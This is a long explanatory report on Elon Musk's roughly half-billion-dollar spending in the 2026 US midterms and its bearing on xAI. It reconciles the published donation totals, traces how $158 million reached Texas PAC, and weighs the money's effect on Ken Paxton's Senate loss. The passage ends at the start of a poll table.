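# Elon Musk's 2026 midterm spending and its consequences for xAI

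## Musk, xAI and the rules on political money

Elon Musk runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. He also controls xAI, an artificial intelligence company owned by SpaceX that makes the chatbot Grok. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, he gave roughly half a billion dollars to help the Republican Party keep its majorities in Congress, more than any other known donor, but the party lost both. Congress can investigate xAI and pass laws that govern it, state attorneys general can sue it, towns can refuse its data centers, and investors can sell their SpaceX shares. Some of this pressure began long before the election, so the election's effect is easy to overstate.

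### What xAI makes and who owns it

Musk founded xAI in 2023. Its main product is Grok, a family of large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then answer questions or write on request). People use it through an app, a website or the social network X, formerly Twitter. The company also sells business subscriptions, a government version called xAI Gov, and Imagine, which generates pictures and video. It trains its models in its own data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, reports that X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users, of whom about 117 million used Grok's AI features.

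xAI has been through two mergers, both between companies that Musk already controlled. xAI acquired X on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. Gerut (2026) reported the second deal the same day in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. Two days later, in *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026), Bloomberg reported that xAI had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other companies.

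xAI's name has changed more often than its ownership. On May 6, 2026, Musk announced that xAI would stop being a separate company and become "SpaceXAI, the AI products from SpaceX", Bernama reported in *Musk Says XAI To No Longer Operate As Separate Company* (2026). The brand changed in July, the Chinese financial daily Securities Times reported in *马斯克突爆大消息，“SpaceXAI”将更名为“SpaceXSI”* (2026). On October 4, Musk posted that the unit would become SpaceXSI. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that President Donald Trump wanted people to use instead of "artificial intelligence", Reuters explained in *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

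Press accounts disagree about xAI's legal status. dev.ua's *Elon Musk liquidated xAI and created SpaceXAI*, which follows a Business Insider story, reports that xAI ceased to exist as a legal entity. But in late November, Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026) called SpaceXSI a subsidiary of SpaceX and listed it as a separate defendant. Either way, SpaceX owns the business, and all of these names refer to xAI.

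SpaceX shares began trading on the Nasdaq on June 12, 2026, under the symbol SPCX. The company sold more than 555 million shares at $135 each and raised about $75 billion, the largest initial public offering ever. The shares closed that day at $160.95, which valued SpaceX at more than $2 trillion and made Musk the first trillionaire, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Outside shareholders got very little say because Musk holds a class of stock with ten votes a share, and SpaceX calculated that he would have about 82.4% of the votes after the offering.

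### Why a threat to SpaceX is a threat to xAI

xAI spends far more than it earns, and the rest of SpaceX makes up part of the difference. The company reports its results in three segments. Connectivity is mostly Starlink, the satellite internet service. The AI segment includes X as well as Grok and the data centers, so its revenue overstates what Grok alone brings in.

| SpaceX segment, 2025 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
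| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space | $4.1 billion | −$0.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Connectivity | $11.4 billion | +$4.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| AI | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |

The AI segment's loss exceeded Starlink's operating profit. The gap widened in the first three months of 2026, when the AI segment lost another $2.5 billion and accounted for $7.7 billion of capital spending, about three quarters of the company's total.

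Federal agencies supplied about a fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, some $3.7 billion, which is more than its AI segment took in from all customers. The government can cancel these contracts at its convenience, and Congress funds them year by year. In June, five months before the election, SpaceX told investors that its standing with federal agencies could depend on which party held the presidency or either chamber of Congress. SpaceX also needs federal permission for much of what it plans for xAI. Musk wants to put AI data centers in orbit and launch the first satellites as early as 2028, which would require launch licenses from the Federal Aviation Administration and radio spectrum from the Federal Communications Commission.

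A hostile Congress probably could not cut off xAI's funding quickly. Trump remains president, and his appointees run the agencies that sign the contracts and grant the licenses. The $75 billion from the share sale alone would cover more than two years of AI capital spending at the pace of early 2026, although SpaceX also owed $29 billion at the end of March. Slower damage is more plausible over the next two years, through smaller appropriations, inquiries that take up executives' time, and investors who become less willing to fund the losses.

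Governments can also penalize one of Musk's companies for the conduct of another, even if the two haven't merged. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts and other financial assets over alleged offenses by X, when the two businesses had only Musk in common. SpaceX cited the episode in its prospectus as a warning that governments may punish it for the actions of its owners or their other companies. SpaceX and X have been much more closely connected since February 2026. Rankin reported that the suits Virginia and Oregon filed over Grok's images name SpaceX itself as a defendant.

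### How one person can legally give so much

For the 2026 elections, federal law allowed an individual to give a candidate up to $3,500 per election. Primary and general elections count separately, so Musk could give a Senate candidate $7,000 in total. Almost everything else he gave had to go somewhere other than a candidate's campaign.

That route dates from 2010. The Supreme Court had already held in 1976, in *Buckley v. Valeo*, that the government could not cap what a person independently spends on promoting a candidate. In January 2010, in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, it extended this freedom to corporations and labor unions. The majority reasoned that spending does not corrupt a candidate if it is not coordinated with that candidate. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission*, a federal appeals court concluded that gifts to groups that only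 spend independently cannot corrupt candidates either, so the law may not limit them. These groups soon became known as super PACs. They may raise and spend as much as they like on elections, but they may not give to candidates. Billionaires could already buy advertisements on their own before 2010, and the rulings also let them give unlimited money to an organization that professionals run and other donors help fund.

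The key category in these rules is the independent expenditure, which is money that a group spends for or against a named candidate without coordinating with any campaign. But in 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these laws and publishes reports of the money, advised that a super PAC could coordinate its door-to-door canvassing with a campaign. America PAC, the super PAC that Musk founded that year, specialized in canvassing.

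Another rule bars federal contractors from giving to candidates, parties or super PACs in federal elections, but their owners and executives may give their own money. This is why the donations come from Musk and not from SpaceX, which depends partly on government contracts. Musk can be the country's largest donor even though he holds four fifths of the company's votes.

Super PACs have to name their donors, but many politically active nonprofits do not, as long as elections are not their main purpose. These nonprofits can also give to super PACs, which then report the nonprofit as the donor instead of the original giver. The disclosed total for any donor is therefore a minimum.

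Super PACs' donor reports can also come too late for voters to see them. A super PAC on the quarterly schedule had until October 15, 2026 to report what it received from July through September. A report on the first two weeks of October was due on October 22, and the next, covering the period through November 23, was due on December 3, a month after the election. Someone who gives in the last weeks of a campaign can therefore remain unnamed until after the vote. Groups must disclose large independent expenditures within a day or two as an election nears, but those notices list what a group bought and for which race, not who paid. Musk's representatives gave the figures for his summer donations to the *New York Times* and Reuters a few days before the October 15 deadline, according to *How Elon Musk Learned to Love Political Spending Again* (de Guzman, 2026).

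### Musk's road back to Republican giving

Musk made more than $290 million in political donations in 2024, about $100 million more than the next-largest donor, according to SAN's *Musk backs GOP in 2026 despite Trump fallout and past third‑party talk*. Most of the money went to help elect Trump, who then put Musk in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an effort to cut federal spending. Democrats now want to investigate DOGE. Musk had spoken of it saving as much as $2 trillion, but by April 2025 he was claiming $150 billion.

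His first clear defeat came that same month. In Wisconsin's Supreme Court election, Musk and groups tied to him spent at least $21 million backing the conservative, Brad Schimel. The money paid for canvassers and $100 payments to voters who signed a petition against "activist judges", and three signers received $1 million each. The liberal candidate, Susan Crawford, made Musk the main subject of the campaign and won. Riccardi and Beaumont (2025), in *Elon Musk defeated in Wisconsin Supreme Court race*, reported that in the count late that night, Schimel trailed by four percentage points more than the Republican-backed candidate for state schools superintendent on the same ballot. Musk's presence seems to have lost Schimel votes, but the races differed in other ways too, since the court race drew more money than the schools race or any previous judicial election.

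On May 20, 2025, Musk told a Bloomberg forum in Qatar that he would do "a lot less" political spending. "I think I've done enough," he said. He added that he would spend in the future if he saw a reason to (Megerian and Ivanova, 2025, *Elon Musk says he'll do 'a lot less' political spending*).

He left DOGE at the end of that month and fell out with Trump almost immediately. Musk attacked Trump's main tax and spending law, the "Big Beautiful Bill", and Trump threatened to cancel the federal contracts of Musk's companies, as Stocktwits recounted in *Musk’s Possible Political Reentry Included As ‘Risk Factor’ In SpaceX Tender Offer*. This was the most direct political threat to SpaceX's revenue up to then, and it came from a Republican. The threat faded along with the quarrel, and federal agencies still provided a fifth of SpaceX's revenue that year.

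In July Musk announced a new party, the America Party. SpaceX, which was then buying and selling shares privately, warned investors that its chief executive might again "devote significant time and energy" to politics, according to The Daily Beast's *SpaceX Warns Investors About Major Elon Musk ‘Risk Factor’*. Vice President JD Vance urged Musk's allies to talk him out of the party, and Musk set the plan aside. In 2026 he was donating to Republicans again, and by mid-October he had spent $366 million on the cycle.

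### The reasons he gave

Musk has explained himself mostly in short posts on X. When he announced his support for the Republicans in the midterms, he wrote that "America is toast if the radical left wins" and that Democrats would open the way to illegal immigration and fraud. He did not say what kind of fraud he meant. He had used the word about government payments during his time at DOGE, but voting rules have also long been one of his causes. On the night of the Wisconsin defeat, he took comfort in the voters' decision to add a photo ID requirement to the state constitution. He also said that race could decide "the fate of Western civilization".

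Musk did not mention AI policy in any of these statements, nor did he say that he was giving to stop AI regulation, protect xAI from investigators or win contracts for Grok. He did have a business interest in the result, because his own company had told investors that control of Congress mattered to it. He also renamed xAI to suit the president's vocabulary a month before the vote, which suggests that he cared what the White House thought. But this does not prove that he gave money to help his business. He was already talking about immigration, elections and the courts in early 2025, before SpaceX owned xAI, though this is only weak evidence against a hidden AI motive because he had controlled xAI himself since 2023. The best-supported reading is that he meant what he said about Democrats, and that his companies stood to gain if he succeeded.

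On November 3, 2026 Democrats won both the House of Representatives and the Senate. They take control in January 2027.

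## How much Musk gave and where it went

Musk gave about $515 million to political groups and candidates for the 2026 elections. One group returned $20 million after the vote, which leaves about $495 million. Both figures are minimums, because he also gave to nonprofits that do not name their donors. Three Republican super PACs received most of the money. Nearly half of what he had given by mid-October supported Republicans in Texas.

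### Why the published totals differ

News organizations put Musk's giving at between $445.6 million and $515 million. They mostly agree on the individual gifts, but they stopped counting on different dates and used different public records.

The lowest figure, based on federal filings alone, is $445.6 million through October 14, including money from United States of America Inc., a nonprofit that Musk controls (Mesa, 2026, *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*). OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, arrived at almost the same sum. FEC records listed only a little over $110 million as Musk's individual contributions (Cameron, 2026, *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*). The remaining three quarters or so came through other entities, such as the Elon Musk Revocable Trust.

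The *New York Times* counted $474 million up to the same date. *‘I’ve done enough’: Musk’s midterm donations hit a record $474M* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained that this count also included gifts found in state records and filings with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Two sets of gifts account for nearly all of the $28.4 million difference. About $16 million went to state efforts in Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin. Another $12 million went to the national associations of Republican governors and Republican attorneys general, which report to the IRS instead of the FEC.

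CNBC found another $40.9 million in the reports due on December 3, which added the last weeks of the campaign, according to Porter's *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed* (2026). America PAC received $37.8 million of this in two payments, and the other $3.1 million was in-kind contributions (goods or services instead of cash) just after the election. This brings the federal total to $486.5 million, which matches Bloomberg's figure of $486 million, quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). Kommersant's *Маск потратил $486 млн на поддержку республиканцев на выборах в Конгресс* (2026) presents Bloomberg's figure as the same sum in round numbers, $445 million plus $41 million.

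CNBC put the total at $515 million, probably by adding the $40.9 million in late money to the *Times* count of $474 million, which makes $514.9 million. If so, the gap between Bloomberg's and CNBC's totals is the same $28 million in state and IRS-reported gifts that separated the two earlier totals.

| What is counted | Amount | Running total | Published figure it matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
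| Federal filings through October 14 | $445.6 million | $445.6 million | OpenSecrets |
| Federal filings for the last weeks | +$40.9 million | $486.5 million | Bloomberg |
| State gifts and groups that report to the IRS | about +$28 million | about $515 million | CNBC |
| Refund from America PAC | −$20 million | about $495 million | none |

CNBC also reported the $20 million refund, which America PAC presumably paid from unspent money. CNBC's $515 million total does not seem to subtract the refund, because the contributions add up to that amount without it. Musk therefore gave more than half a billion dollars, but his net cost was probably slightly less than half a billion.

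Even at $474 million, the *Times* found, Musk had given the most of any donor in one election cycle, excluding candidates who funded their own campaigns. Of those, only Michael Bloomberg had spent more, on his 2020 presidential run. The *Times* considered its total almost certainly too low, partly because of the undisclosed gifts to nonprofits.

### The timeline

Musk paused his giving only briefly. He gave roughly $42 million between June 2025 and early February 2026, according to Legal Insurrection's *Elon Musk Pours Millions Into GOP 2026 Midterm Fight* (2026). That included $5 million each, at the end of 2025, to the Senate Leadership Fund and the Congressional Leadership Fund, the main super PACs supporting Republican Senate and House candidates. In January 2026 he gave $10 million to a group backing Nate Morris, a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky.

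In the spring, Musk was still the third-largest donor, at $85 million, behind the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the investor George Soros, according to a *Times* ranking cited by Gizmodo. Fortune (2026) reported that he had given at least $90 million by the end of June.

He then gave three times as much in three months. From July through September he donated $276 million:

- $158 million to the Senate Leadership Fund
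- $76 million to America PAC
- $20 million to the Congressional Leadership Fund
- $10 million to Lone Star Liberty PAC, which supported the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas
- $10 million to the Republican Governors Association
- $2 million to the Republican Attorneys General Association

This brought his total to $366 million, the figure that was public by October 12. The next federal reports, which ran to October 14, raised it to $445.6 million. The difference is about $80 million, but he probably gave more than $90 million in the first two weeks of October, because the $366 million included $12 million for the two associations, which the federal total leaves out. Most of that money must have gone to America PAC, since gifts up to September account for nearly everything that the other two big super PACs received. His giving then fell to $40.9 million in the last weeks.

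### Who received the money

By mid-October the money had gone to these recipients, in the *Times* count that Stanciuc reported:

| Recipient | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| America PAC | $216 million |
| Senate Leadership Fund | $168 million |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | $30 million |
| Other Republican groups and candidates | $44 million |
| State efforts in Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin | $16 million |

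America PAC's share grew after that. Musk's cash gifts to it total about $234 million, including the two late payments and minus the refund. He controlled this money more directly than the rest, which he gave mainly through the party's established organizations. In 2025, by contrast, he had announced a party of his own.

The *Times*, as quoted by Gizmodo in late August, wrote that Musk had donated $15 million to back two candidates "who resonated with him personally". One was Morris in Kentucky, who did not become the nominee. The other was Vivek Ramaswamy, a businessman running for governor of Ohio, whose share must have been about $5 million.

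Musk also supported Texas Governor Greg Abbott's reelection campaign. Texas does not cap individual donations to candidates for governor, so Musk could donate more to Abbott's campaign than federal law would let him donate to a Senate candidate's. The campaign of Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said Musk had given the governor $5.5 million and was his largest donor of the cycle. That sum is about 1 percent of what Musk spent, but a governor has more say than a senator over the land, water and power that Musk's companies use in the state.

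The $2 million for Republican attorneys general is smaller still, although attorneys general can sue xAI under state law. America PAC's spokesman, Andrew Romeo, gave the *Times* a partisan reason for the summer's donations, saying that if Democrats took Washington and won key races for governor and attorney general, the country risked becoming "socialist, woke and borderless". He didn't mention lawsuits against Musk's companies.

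### How $158 million reached Texas

Musk spent the most in support of Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas and the Republican candidate for the Senate. In the spring of 2025 the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, warned its donors that electing Paxton could cost $150 million to $200 million, far more than electing the sitting senator, John Cornyn. Paxton had legal troubles and personal scandals that Democrats could use against him. He won the primary anyway, after Trump endorsed him.

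By late August 2026 Paxton had no television advertising, while his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, was running ads calling him corrupt. *Inside Elon Musk's massive Texas rescue mission* (Isenstadt, 2026) reports that Musk's top political adviser, Chris Young, then called Alex Latcham, the president of the Senate Leadership Fund. Young offered $5 million from Musk to a super PAC supporting Paxton if that group raised another $5 million. Latcham asked for $10 million from Musk, with the super PAC and the Senate Leadership Fund adding $5 million each. Young agreed, and within days Republicans had $20 million for television. Musk's share matches the $10 million that his trust gave Lone Star Liberty PAC.

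Both organizations decided that Texas needed much more. The Republican Party held a convention in Dallas in the second week of September, and at a donor lunch there, Latcham argued for a massive financial intervention. Senate Majority Leader John Thune told the donors that the party needed Texas to keep its majority. ABC News' *How Elon Musk is bankrolling GOP’s hopes in Texas Senate race* (2026) traced the transfers through the filings:

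1. On September 9, the first day of the convention, Musk gave $75 million to the Senate Leadership Fund.
2. On September 10 the fund transferred $75 million to Texas PAC, a new super PAC that existed to support Paxton.
3. On September 23 Musk gave the fund another $83 million.
4. On September 24 the fund transferred $83 million to Texas PAC.

Texas PAC reported receiving $158 million in all. Isenstadt wrote that the Senate Leadership Fund launched the committee on September 11, while ABC News reported that it was founded a few weeks before the first transfer. The committee must have existed by September 10 to receive the money, so September 11 was probably when it launched publicly.

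The matching amounts and one-day gaps make it very likely that Musk gave the fund the $158 million to pass on to Texas PAC. He could legally have given it to Texas PAC himself. By going through the fund, he left the spending to professionals who already ran Senate campaigns. This also kept his name off Texas PAC's donor list, which showed the fund instead. It did not delay disclosure, because the fund had to report his gifts in the same round of filings.

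### What voters could learn before the election

Texans could first see signs of Musk's spending in early September. CBS News' *Elon Musk-backed super PAC reports $800,000 in first burst of midterm spending* reported that America PAC had spent mostly on races in Texas and Maine in August. A day later, Hammann (2026), in *Elon Musk super PAC starts spending to boost Ken Paxton in Texas*, reported that the group had recently spent almost $250,000 supporting Paxton. These sums came from America PAC's notices of independent expenditures. Similar notices could show that Texas PAC was spending heavily, but readers couldn't tell from its name that it was linked to Musk.

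Musk's role became public on October 12, when the *Times* published the $276 million figure. Romeo confirmed it to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News ran as *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026). The filings followed on October 15, and CBS News' *Elon Musk donates over $150 million to Senate GOP group* reported the $158 million that evening. Texas PAC's report listed the Senate Leadership Fund as the source, so voters had to open the fund's report too and compare the dates to find Musk. ABC News published that comparison on October 16, 18 days before the election.

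By October 24, two days after the next reports were due, Times of Oman's *US midterms* (2026) reported that Musk had given more than $442 million. Voters who followed the news could therefore know about more than 90% of his federally reported giving before election day, but not about the last $40.9 million or his undisclosed gifts to nonprofits.

Texans had much less time to learn who was paying for the advertising than these dates suggest, because the money was already being spent in September. Late starts were common in 2026. A CNBC analysis cited by Cameron found that 22 super PACs formed in the last 10 weeks of the race and spent about $637 million.

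### What the money bought

America PAC spent mainly on turnout. It had knocked on doors for Trump in 2024, and in 2026 it rebuilt that operation to reach people who like Trump but often skip elections when he is not on the ballot. Republicans in Texas depended on the PAC's canvassers. The *Times* calculated that Musk had put about $212 million behind Paxton by mid-October, including America PAC's disclosed spending on the race. Subtracting the $158 million and the $10 million for Lone Star Liberty PAC leaves about $44 million for America PAC's own work for Paxton. With the $12.3 million for other Texas groups, Musk's spending in the state came to about $224 million.

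Much of the rest went to television. Texas has many separate media markets, several of them expensive, and the Senate Leadership Fund and MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, each planned tens of millions of dollars in advertising there. Mesa reported that all sides spent more than $500 million on ads in the race, including about $239 million by outside groups backing Paxton. If Texas PAC spent everything it received on advertising, Musk paid for roughly two thirds of that $239 million.

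Money from a super PAC buys less airtime than the same sum from a candidate. Federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest advertising rates in the 60 days before a general election, and super PACs have no such right. This made Talarico's own fundraising worth more than the totals alone suggest. He raised $64 million from July through September, while Paxton raised $18 million.

Some mailers and attack ads from Paxton's allies claimed that Talarico wanted to ban meat and force gender surgery on minors. America PAC posted a debate clip online that cut Talarico off mid-sentence as he talked about the border. X users pointed this out through Community Notes, the network's system for adding corrections to posts. Musk himself attacked Talarico on X and formally endorsed Paxton there in October. His donation totals don't include the value of the audience he could reach there for free.

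Musk's $158 million supported Republicans' wider campaign for a Senate majority as well as Paxton's race in Texas. It made up nearly 58 percent of the $273 million that the Senate Leadership Fund raised from July through September. Without it, the fund would have had to abandon Paxton or take money from other races. Isenstadt reported that Musk's gifts freed cash for Kansas and South Carolina, where Republicans had not expected close contests.

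### The other large donors, and money for AI causes

No other donor came close. Mesa's ranking, which groups some couples and business partners together, uses federal filings through mid-October for Musk:

| Donor | Amount | Side or background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | $445.6 million | Republican |
| Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein | $150 million | Republican; packaging and shipping supplies |
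| One Nation | $137.9 million | Nonprofit arm of the Senate Leadership Fund |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $116.4 million | Technology investors |
| Jeff Yass | $110.4 million | Republican; finance |
| Majority Forward | $104 million | Nonprofit arm of the Democrats' Senate super PAC |
| George and Alexander Soros | $103.4 million | Democratic; finance |
| House Majority Forward | $97.2 million | Democratic-aligned group |
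| Michael Bloomberg | $84.8 million | Democratic; financial information |

Musk gave nearly three times as much as the Uihleins, and more than the $389 million given by the four Democratic donors in the table combined. He also leads by a wide margin in OpenSecrets' data, which has lower figures for some of the others, such as $142 million for Richard Uihlein and $57.9 million for Bloomberg. Those figures are lower because OpenSecrets counts only gifts to groups outside the candidates' campaigns and pairs donors differently.

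The ranking does not show who funded One Nation and Majority Forward, which do not have to name their donors. Musk or any other billionaire in the table could be among them. *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* (Brunet, 2026) found that since the *Citizens United* ruling the 40 largest midterm donors as a group have given more, favored Republicans more and become less transparent. Cryptocurrency companies have joined the group, and labor unions have dropped out. Political giving is concentrated among a few large donors, and Musk is an extreme case. According to the *Times* list by Zdun and Schleifer (2026), in *“Midterms”: quem são os megadoadores do ciclo eleitoral mais caro da história?*, the 20 largest donors put about $2 billion into federal races in 2026. Nearly a quarter of that came from Musk.

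Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech titans, crypto moguls dominate US midterm money race*, which carried an analysis by the news agency AFP, reported that several of the biggest donors gave to super PACs lobbying for less regulation of AI and cryptocurrency. The article was describing the top donors as a group, and none of the recipients that news organizations have named for Musk is an AI super PAC.

The disclosed totals also leave little room for a large gift of this kind. The three big Republican super PACs account for $414 million of the $474 million that the *Times* counted. The state efforts, the two associations, Lone Star Liberty PAC and the group for Morris account for another $48 million. About $12 million remains, and at least some of that went to supporters of other candidates, including a group active in Alaska's Senate race. As far as the public record goes, Musk spent his half billion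 dollars on electing Republicans and gave nothing to the AI industry's own campaign groups, though he could have paid for AI advocacy through a nonprofit without anyone outside knowing.

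## What the money changed

Republicans lost most of the races where Musk spent heavily. In Texas, where he spent the most, Ken Paxton lost by 12 points and did about six points worse than other Republicans on the same ballot. Polls barely moved while Musk's allies were spending his money. The money probably had a small effect on votes, far too small to change the winner in Texas, and it is unclear whether it helped or hurt Paxton.

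### The Texas result

James Talarico beat Paxton 55.1% to 43% in a state that Trump had carried by 13.7 points two years earlier. He was the first Democrat to win a Texas Senate seat since 1988. Polling averages had put his lead at about three points, and he told CNN the next day that he hadn't known he would win by double digits.

*How Texas turned against Ken Paxton* (Radcliffe, 2026) uses county results to show that Talarico won the biggest cities by huge margins. He led by 33 points in Harris County (Houston) and by 58.5 points in Travis County (Austin). He also won long-Republican suburbs, including Collin County north of Dallas, by 12.1 points. In the heavily Hispanic counties of South Texas, where Trump had gained ground in 2024, Talarico won by around 40 to 55 points. Paxton kept most of rural Texas, but few people live there. He won Armstrong County by more than 75 points, but fewer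 than 1,000 people voted in it.

Even the rural vote disappointed Republicans. *Republicans lost ground in rural Texas* (Ford, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reported that Talarico gained ground in the Panhandle, in the far north of the state, and that rural Texans along the Louisiana border stayed home. Ted Cruz, the state's other senator, said evangelical Christians had turned out in smaller numbers and with less fervor than before. "Tragically, we alienated rural America," he added.

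This was a poor return for America PAC, which had built its Texas operation to bring out Trump voters who skip other elections. Trump received about 6.4 million votes in Texas in 2024, and Paxton received 4.25 million. Turnout always falls in a midterm, but Talarico received 5.4 million votes, more than the 4.8 million Kamala Harris won there as the Democratic presidential candidate.

Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott, and Democrats won every other statewide office in Texas. They also won Republican-held Senate seats in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio and South Carolina. Musk's money had supported Republicans directly in Maine and indirectly in Kansas and South Carolina.

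Republican Andy Barr won Kentucky's Senate seat, but Musk's $10 million had gone to a group supporting Nate Morris, Barr's rival for the nomination. In Alaska, where Musk had also given to a political group, the race between Republican Senator Dan Sullivan and Democrat Mary Peltola was still too close to call the morning after the election.

### Why the Texas figure varies

News reports give Musk's spending in Texas as about $160 million, over $200 million or $225 million. The larger figures include the smaller ones:

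- **About $160 million** is the $158 million that passed through the Senate Leadership Fund to Texas PAC. When ABC News wrote in October that Musk was spending more than $150 million against Talarico, it meant this money.
- **Over $200 million** covers the whole Senate race. With Lone Star Liberty PAC and America PAC's own work for Paxton included, it comes to about $212 million.
- **$225 million** covers the whole state, including Abbott's campaign for governor. This is OpenSecrets' minimum, as reported in NPR's *Elon Musk will face scrutiny from Democrats after midterms* (2026).

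By the middle figure, Musk alone spent more backing Paxton than the roughly $146 million Talarico raised from all his donors over the whole campaign. Musk spent about $50 per vote Paxton received, while Talarico raised about $27 per vote he received, though outside groups helped him too. The largest known donor on Talarico's side was LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who directed $16.5 million to support him, according to Mesa.

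The gap in airtime was smaller than the gap in dollars, because super PACs are not entitled to the low rates that stations must give candidates in the last 60 days before the election. That period began on September 4, and Musk's first $75 million for Texas arrived on September 9, so his allies bought nearly all of their airtime while Talarico had this advantage. If stations charged super PACs twice the candidate rate, for example, the $239 million that outside groups spent on ads for Paxton would buy the airtime a candidate could get for about $120 million.

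### How Musk became a campaign issue

Musk's posts about Talarico were harsher than most of the paid advertising. He wrote that the "fate of Texas and America is at stake". He accused Talarico of wanting open borders to "legalize everyone to gain a permanent majority to end democracy in America". Two days before the election he posted that Talarico "will vote to trans your kids".

When Musk's money started arriving in September, Democrats said they would make him a lightning rod in close races. Talarico's campaign was more careful at first. Mesa reported that the campaign had not set out to run against Musk, whom many Texans still admire as an entrepreneur. Its ads instead warned that Musk could buy the state, so voters who liked his rockets could still object to his donations.

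Talarico became blunter after newspapers reported the size of Musk's donations. On October 19 he told the television channel MS NOW that Musk wanted "his very own personal United States senator" and was trying to buy a state park in South Texas. He offered no evidence of a deal to give Musk the park in return for his donations, and Abbott said that officials were not about to vote on selling it. By the end of the campaign Talarico was telling crowds that Musk wanted Texas's land, water and tax dollars. Paxton, who kept a low profile in the final weeks, did not talk about Musk.

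Hinojosa pointed to the $5.5 million that Musk had given Abbott and went to court for more than 1,000 pages of unredacted communications between Musk and the governor's office. A Travis County judge ruled for her in October, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. Abbott's press secretary called the case a "sham lawsuit". Voters went to the polls without seeing the documents, so Hinojosa could argue that Abbott was being secretive but had no proof that he had done Musk a favor.

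In his victory speech, Talarico said Texans had sent a message to "every trillionaire mega donor". Musk is the only known donor who fits that description. Winners often credit their own message, so the speech is not evidence that Talarico's message won the election.

### Why the scorecards disagree

Some reports suggest that almost all of Musk's money went to losing candidates, while others suggest that most of his candidates won. Both can be true if he spent far more on the candidates who lost than on those who won.

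Wired calculated that over 99% of the traceable money Musk put into decided races went to races his side lost, according to Political Wire's *Voters Set $400 Million of Elon Musk's Money On Fire* (2026). The BBC, counting candidates rather than money, found that 44 of the 106 he backed had lost, as Porter reported, so up to 62 (58%) may have won.

An early filing by America PAC helps to explain the difference. By September 3 the group had reported 44 payments for campaign materials, totaling $800,475.74, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s America PAC enters the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). The smallest were about $500, including one for Thomas Kean Jr., a Republican congressman from New Jersey. The two largest were $123,000 for Paxton and $123,000 against Talarico. These two Texas payments made up 31% of the money, and the other 42 averaged about $13,000.

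Texas is so large a share of Musk's spending that it almost entirely determines any score weighted by dollars, whereas a count of candidates gives Kean and Paxton equal weight. As an illustration, if all 42 of the smaller payments had supported winners, Musk would look very successful in a count of candidates. But with the $158 million that reached Texas PAC later that month included, 99.7% of the money would still have gone to the losing side.

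The Wired figure also depends on how Wired treated Kentucky. Musk's $10 million for Morris is well over 1% of his spending on particular races. If Wired had credited that money to a Republican victory because Barr won, the losing share would have fallen below 99%. Wired must have either counted the money as a loss, because Morris lost the nomination, or left it out, and both choices are reasonable.

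A third count is harsher than the BBC's. The day after the election, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* that Musk's candidates had won only one of 21 races. She did not say how she chose the 21. They can't include all the House candidates who received small sums from America PAC, so she probably counted only races in which he spent a significant amount. Reports that most of his candidates lost are therefore plausible for the races where he spent heavily, but wrong for the full list of people he supported.

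The BBC's count may also overstate Musk's influence, because some of the winners hardly needed his help. In Texas, the Republican legislature redrew the districts in 2025 to favor its party. Republicans then won 24 of the state's 38 U.S. House seats with 46.9% of the vote, while Democrats received 52.6%. A donor could have given a small sum to each of those 24 winners without affecting any of the results.

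### Whether the money moved votes

None of these counts measures the effect of the money, because they don't show what would have happened without it. Donors like Musk also send the most money to candidates in trouble. The Senate Leadership Fund asked for help in Texas because it feared Paxton would lose. Heavy spending would therefore be correlated with defeat even if every advertisement won votes.

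The national swing toward Democrats makes the effect of Musk's spending even harder to judge. Democrats gained almost everywhere in November 2026, including in states where he spent little. His money may have helped candidates without being enough to overcome that swing, so their defeats don't show that it was useless.

A better test is to compare Paxton with other Republicans who faced the same voters on the same day but had no donor spending $212 million on their races.

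| Texas race, November 2026 | Democrat | Republican | Democratic lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Senate (Talarico–Paxton) | 55.1% | 43.0% | 12.1 points |
| Attorney general (Johnson–Middleton) | 52.4% | 45.9% | 6.5 points |
| Lieutenant governor (Goodwin–Patrick) | 51.7% | 45.6% | 6.1 points |
| US House, all districts combined | 52.6% | 46.9% | 5.7 points |

Paxton received about 253,000 fewer votes than Mayes Middleton, the Republican who ran to succeed him as attorney general, so at least that many Texans voted for Middleton but not for Paxton. Any help Paxton got from Musk's advertising didn't offset his other disadvantages relative to the rest of his party. The gap is weak evidence about America PAC's canvassing, however, because a Republican whom a canvasser persuades to vote will probably support the whole ticket. Successful canvassing would have helped Middleton as much as Paxton.

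Polls allow a second test. Nine pollsters surveyed the race between mid-July and September 14, before most of Musk's money could reach voters, and surveyed it again in a poll that ended in October or later. The table shows Talarico's lead in each pollster's last poll from each period.

| Pollster | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
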